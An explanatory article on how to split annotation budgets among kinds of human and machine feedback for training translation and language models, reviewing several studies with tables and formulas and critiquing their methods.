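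The best split also depends on why a marked sentence is less useful than a corrected one. If marks are only noisier, collecting more of them makes up the difference. When each marked sentence is a fifth as useful as a corrected one, five of them equal one corrected sentence, whatever the shape of the curve, and the threshold stays at 20%. But marks cannot record a missing article, however many are collected. If the remaining errors are mostly omissions, marks eventually stop helping, and further hours should go to corrections.

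Diminishing returns can also make a mixture the better choice. Suppose $h$ hours of marking improve the model by $2\sqrt{h}$ and $h$ hours of correcting improve it by $\sqrt{h}$. Ten hours of marking give a gain of 6.3, while eight hours of marking and two of correcting give $2\sqrt{8} + \sqrt{2} \approx 7.1$. The mixture is better only if the two gains add up, which requires the model to learn different things from marks and corrections.

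### A model that chooses the feedback

Developers rarely know these curves in advance. Kreutzer and Riezler trained a second model, the regulator, to choose the feedback while a German-English translation model adapted to TED talks. Each round went as follows:

1. The translation model translates a batch of 32 sentences.
2. For each sentence, the regulator reads the source and the translation and chooses a correction, a marking, self-training or nothing.
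3. The user supplies the requested feedback, and a program records its cost.
4. The translation model trains on the batch.
5. The program measures how much the model's BLEU on a separate set of sentences has changed.
6. A policy gradient step makes the regulator's well-rewarded choices more probable.

The reward for a choice is the improvement divided by the cost:

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{c + \alpha}$$

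Here $\Delta$ is the change in BLEU, $c$ is the human effort the feedback takes, and $\alpha = 1$ prevents division by zero. A correction takes one unit of effort per character edited, and a marking takes one unit per word clicked. The user marks correct words, as in the simulation by Petrushkov and colleagues. Self-training takes no human effort, because the model learns from its own translation with part of its attention mechanism randomly switched off.

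In two of the paper's examples, a marking has a cost of 9 and a correction a cost of 59. For the same improvement, the rewards would be 1/10 for the marking, 1/60 for the correction and 1 for self-training. The regulator gets only one value of $\Delta$ for all 32 sentences, so rewards within a batch differ only because of cost. When BLEU rises, training reinforces the lowest-cost choices most, even if a correction caused the rise. The regulator can learn the value of corrections only from differences between batches that contain more of them and batches that contain fewer.

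The table shows test results, with each model's cost up to the point where it did best on the separate sentences.

| Feedback | BLEU | TER | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 24.84 | 62.42 | – |
| Corrections only | 25.60 | 61.86 | 417,000 |
| Markings only | 25.10 | 62.12 | 32,000 |
| Self-training only | 25.33 | 61.96 | 0 |
| Regulator: correct or mark | 25.27 | 61.91 | 88,000 |
| Regulator: correct, mark or self-train | 25.23 | 62.07 | 18,000 |
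| Regulator: all four options | 25.23 | 62.02 | 68,000 |

Kreutzer and Riezler report that the regulated models gained 0.4 to 0.5 BLEU at up to 23 times lower cost than full correction. They report a gain of 0.6 for full correction, though it gained nearly 0.8 on the test set. By either figure, the regulated models achieved more than half of full correction's improvement.

However, self-training alone scored slightly higher on BLEU than any regulated model and needed no human work. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the human feedback used by the regulated models was worth the effort.

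The regulator with three options chose self-training most often. With a fourth option, it mostly chose to skip the sentence. It did not seem to request human feedback more often for difficult sentences. Its results closely matched those of a rule that ignores the sentence, 75% of the time picks the feedback type with the best average reward, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The regulator learned this ratio automatically, but a developer could get much the same result by trying a few fixed mixtures.

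Kreutzer and Riezler then applied the trained regulators to literary books without training them further. The regulator that chose between corrections and markings reached 15.00 BLEU, compared with 14.87 for full correction, 14.73 for self-training and 14.19 for the baseline. Book translations are often loose, so a reference may be a confusing correction of a literal machine translation. The reported annotation effort for this experiment can't be right, since full correction supposedly took a billion character edits for 46,770 sentences, or more than 20,000 per sentence.

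On the same books, the regulated models did better than active learning, with less annotation effort. An active learner requests labels only for selected examples, in this case full corrections for a fixed share of each batch, the sentences where the translation model was most uncertain. This comparison favours the regulators that could also train on the other sentences without human feedback. A fairer baseline would use corrections for the uncertain sentences and self-training for the rest.

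Three simplifications limit how well the results apply to real annotators. A program produced the feedback by comparing translations with references, so the simulated user never got tired or missed an error. Self-training was assigned zero cost, although it takes computing time and can reinforce mistakes, and Kreutzer and Riezler suspect that this explains the regulator's strong preference for low-cost feedback. The reward counts only the immediate change in BLEU, so the regulator underuses corrections whose benefits come later. The regulated models were ahead until the total cost reached 80,000 to 120,000, depending on which kinds of feedback they could choose, after which full correction overtook them.

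A real project would also have to pay for step 5, because measuring BLEU requires reference translations.

### Keep, delete or substitute

The choice of feedback can also vary within a sentence. The method of Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2019), in *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation*, asks about individual words while the model is still translating. The model measures its uncertainty at each word by the entropy of its predictions:

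$$H_t = -\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_\theta(y \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model stops translating when the entropy is above 1 and has risen by more than half since the previous word. The user then sees the partial translation and judges only the words with entropy above 1. They can keep or delete each of these words or, in one version, substitute the right word. Kept and substituted words get a reward of 0.5, and deleted words get −0.1. The model trains on these rewards immediately and translates again, with the user's answers as constraints. Each sentence took a little over three rounds on average.

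A program again played the user. It simulated about 18,500 sentences of news commentary for each language pair.

| Training | French-English BLEU | Actions per sentence | German-English BLEU | Actions per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.70 | – | 22.66 | – |
| Keep and delete | 28.16 | 13.7 | 25.28 | 13.1 |
| Keep, delete and substitute | 28.52 | 7.4 | 26.91 | 7.7 |
| Full corrections | 29.10 | – | 27.40 | – |

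Keeping and deleting achieved 79% of the gain from full corrections for French but only 55% for German. Adding substitutions raised the shares to 87% for French and 90% for German.

Substitution also appears to save effort in the table, which counts each substitution as one action even though the user has to type the word. In the 2020 study, annotators needed about 10 clicks and keystrokes for each word they changed. At that rate, the version with substitutions takes about 60 actions per sentence, more than four times as many as keeping and deleting. The additional 1.6 BLEU points may justify the extra effort for German, but the 0.4 points for French probably don't.

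Here too, the simulated user rejected correct wording that wasn't in the reference. In one sentence it deleted "amount", a correct translation of the German "Menge", because the reference had "quantity". The model then produced "volume" and finally "supply", which are both worse. Lam and colleagues explain that penalising "amount" also made words with similar meanings less likely, including "quantity".

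Asking only about uncertain words misses errors the model is confident about. If the model wrongly gives "starb" a probability of 0.9 and "tötete" the remaining 0.1, the entropy is only 0.33, so the system never asks the user about the verb.

### Combining kinds of feedback

Later studies of language models have mostly divided budgets between written answers and preferences. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) made over 1,000 fine-tuning runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using only written answers worked best. As the total grew beyond that, so did the best share for preferences. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them written answers.

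Leaving out written answers hurt results, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered without showing any working, and training on preferences alone did not teach it the step-by-step format. Training on written answers first, using less than 10% of the budget, improved results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price of a written answer from ten times that of a preference to a fifth of it. At most prices, it worked better to buy some written answers first and then mainly preferences. Written answers were the better purchase only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper than preferences. The study did not include markings or corrections, but the cold start suggests a similar order for them. A small set of corrections could teach the model what it never produces by itself, and cheaper markings could then refine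 its output.

Using more kinds of feedback doesn't always help. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of feedback on groups of similar situations. They trained a reward model on each kind and used these models to train agents in ten control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk. Averaging all six models matched the best single model in one task but did no better than a typical single model in another. The average drew on six times as much feedback, so it would look worse with an equal budget. They leave open how an agent should choose which kind to request.

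A developer can also postpone the choice until users have tried the results. Misra and colleagues trained separate models on the different kinds of feedback contained in user edits, then let a bandit algorithm decide which model answers each request. At request $t$ it picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $C$ is the total amount of editing that the model's answers have needed, $N$ is how often the algorithm has picked that model, and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores. The second term gives rarely used models another chance. This adapts to users who edit differently from those in the training data. It avoids the regulator's problem of judging feedback by the first small improvement, since training has finished by then, but the developer has to train and store several models.

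### Human and machine judgements at the same price

Machine feedback makes the price differences much larger. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference costs $1.30 and a synthetic example costs one or two cents. The synthetic price covers generating both answers and having a model vote 32 times on which answer is better. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each source.

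Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or fell slightly. Human data on helpfulness caught up only at $13,000, and for only two of the three models. On summarisation it never caught up. Human data did no better than synthetic data at any budget where both were tested.

The human curves also contradicted the assumption that the first examples are the most valuable. The table shows how often a judge preferred Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries to reference summaries after the model was trained on human preferences.

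| Human examples | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

With a curve like this, splitting a small budget equally can leave every kind of feedback below the amount at which it starts to help. Mixtures also did poorly in this study. On summarisation, Llama 3.1 8B reached 72% with synthetic data alone and 59% with human data alone, but only 52 to 56% when Banerjee and colleagues spent 95 to 99% of $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data.

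A language model judged all of these comparisons, and it may favour text written and selected by other models. On 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The sources also differed both in the answers and in who judged them, so the study doesn't isolate the value of a human opinion.

### Sending only hard cases to people

A developer can have a model label everything and ask people to check the labels most likely to be wrong, instead of mixing sources at random. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on its choices. They treated a label as suspect if the reward model scored the rejected answer higher or scored the two answers about the same. They flipped the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly and sent the next most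 doubtful ones to people, then trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

With human labels for 6% of a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. A language model trained on the resulting labels beat its starting version in 58.1% of comparisons. That figure was 55.7% when humans labeled the whole dataset and 52.5% when they labeled a random 6%.

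But five rounds of targeted labelling alone raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. The full method, which also repeats each human label several times in the training data and leaves out many doubtful machine labels, reached 87.7%. If the random baseline lacked these two steps, much of the method's advantage over it may have come from cleaning the data. The human labels came from the existing dataset. Banerjee and colleagues cite only 63% agreement between annotators on its helpfulness data, so an accuracy near 90% is surprising.

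At the retailer Wayfair, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, divided work between a cheap model, the same model with extended reasoning, and people. The task was to decide whether a product image satisfied 11 rules. Their router predicts each model's chance of being right, $\hat p_d$ for the cheap model and $\hat p_r$ for the reasoning model. It sends an image to people if both chances are low or if both models will probably fail. Otherwise it pays for reasoning only if

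$$\hat p_r - \hat p_d > \lambda\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta C$ is the extra cost and $\lambda$ is the price that training puts on it. Like the reward in Kreutzer and Riezler's method, this weighs an expected gain against its cost, but it does so separately for each item.

The cheap model was right on 68.0% of images and the reasoning model on 69.3%. Both were wrong on 20.9%, where choosing between them could not help. Routing raised accuracy to 82.8% and sent 21.7% of images to people, whose decisions Lyu and colleagues counted as correct. Sending the same share of images to people at random and leaving the rest to the cheap model would give about 75% accuracy, so roughly half of the improvement came from choosing which images to send. A simpler rule based on the models' stated confidence reached 82.0% with 20.0% sent to people. The router used less reasoning than this rule, but training and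 tuning it took almost 8,000 labelled images.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, use two uncertainty thresholds to divide items among the same three kinds of annotator. They set the thresholds so that, with high probability, the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit. On common benchmarks, the method cut annotation costs by 78.5%.

Items that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its human annotators were not experts in every kind of mathematics and coding problem, and that models with tools were far more efficient on such problems and usually cheaper. Human time is better spent where people know something the model doesn't, such as what a customer wanted or how a translation sounds to a native speaker.

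*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a finding that showing annotators a model's label made them defer to it without making them faster. In the paper's own method for historical documents, reviewers see two conflicting model outputs instead of one suggestion.

These studies route whole labels, not error markings. Current models mark errors so differently from people that a router for markings would have to send many sentences to annotators. Like the keep-and-delete method, it could also miss errors where the model is confident. Checking a small random sample of the confident cases would show how common these missed errors are. If 3% of 10,000 unchecked sentences contain a missed error, a sample of 300 should include about nine of them and would take 50 minutes to check at 10 seconds per sentence.
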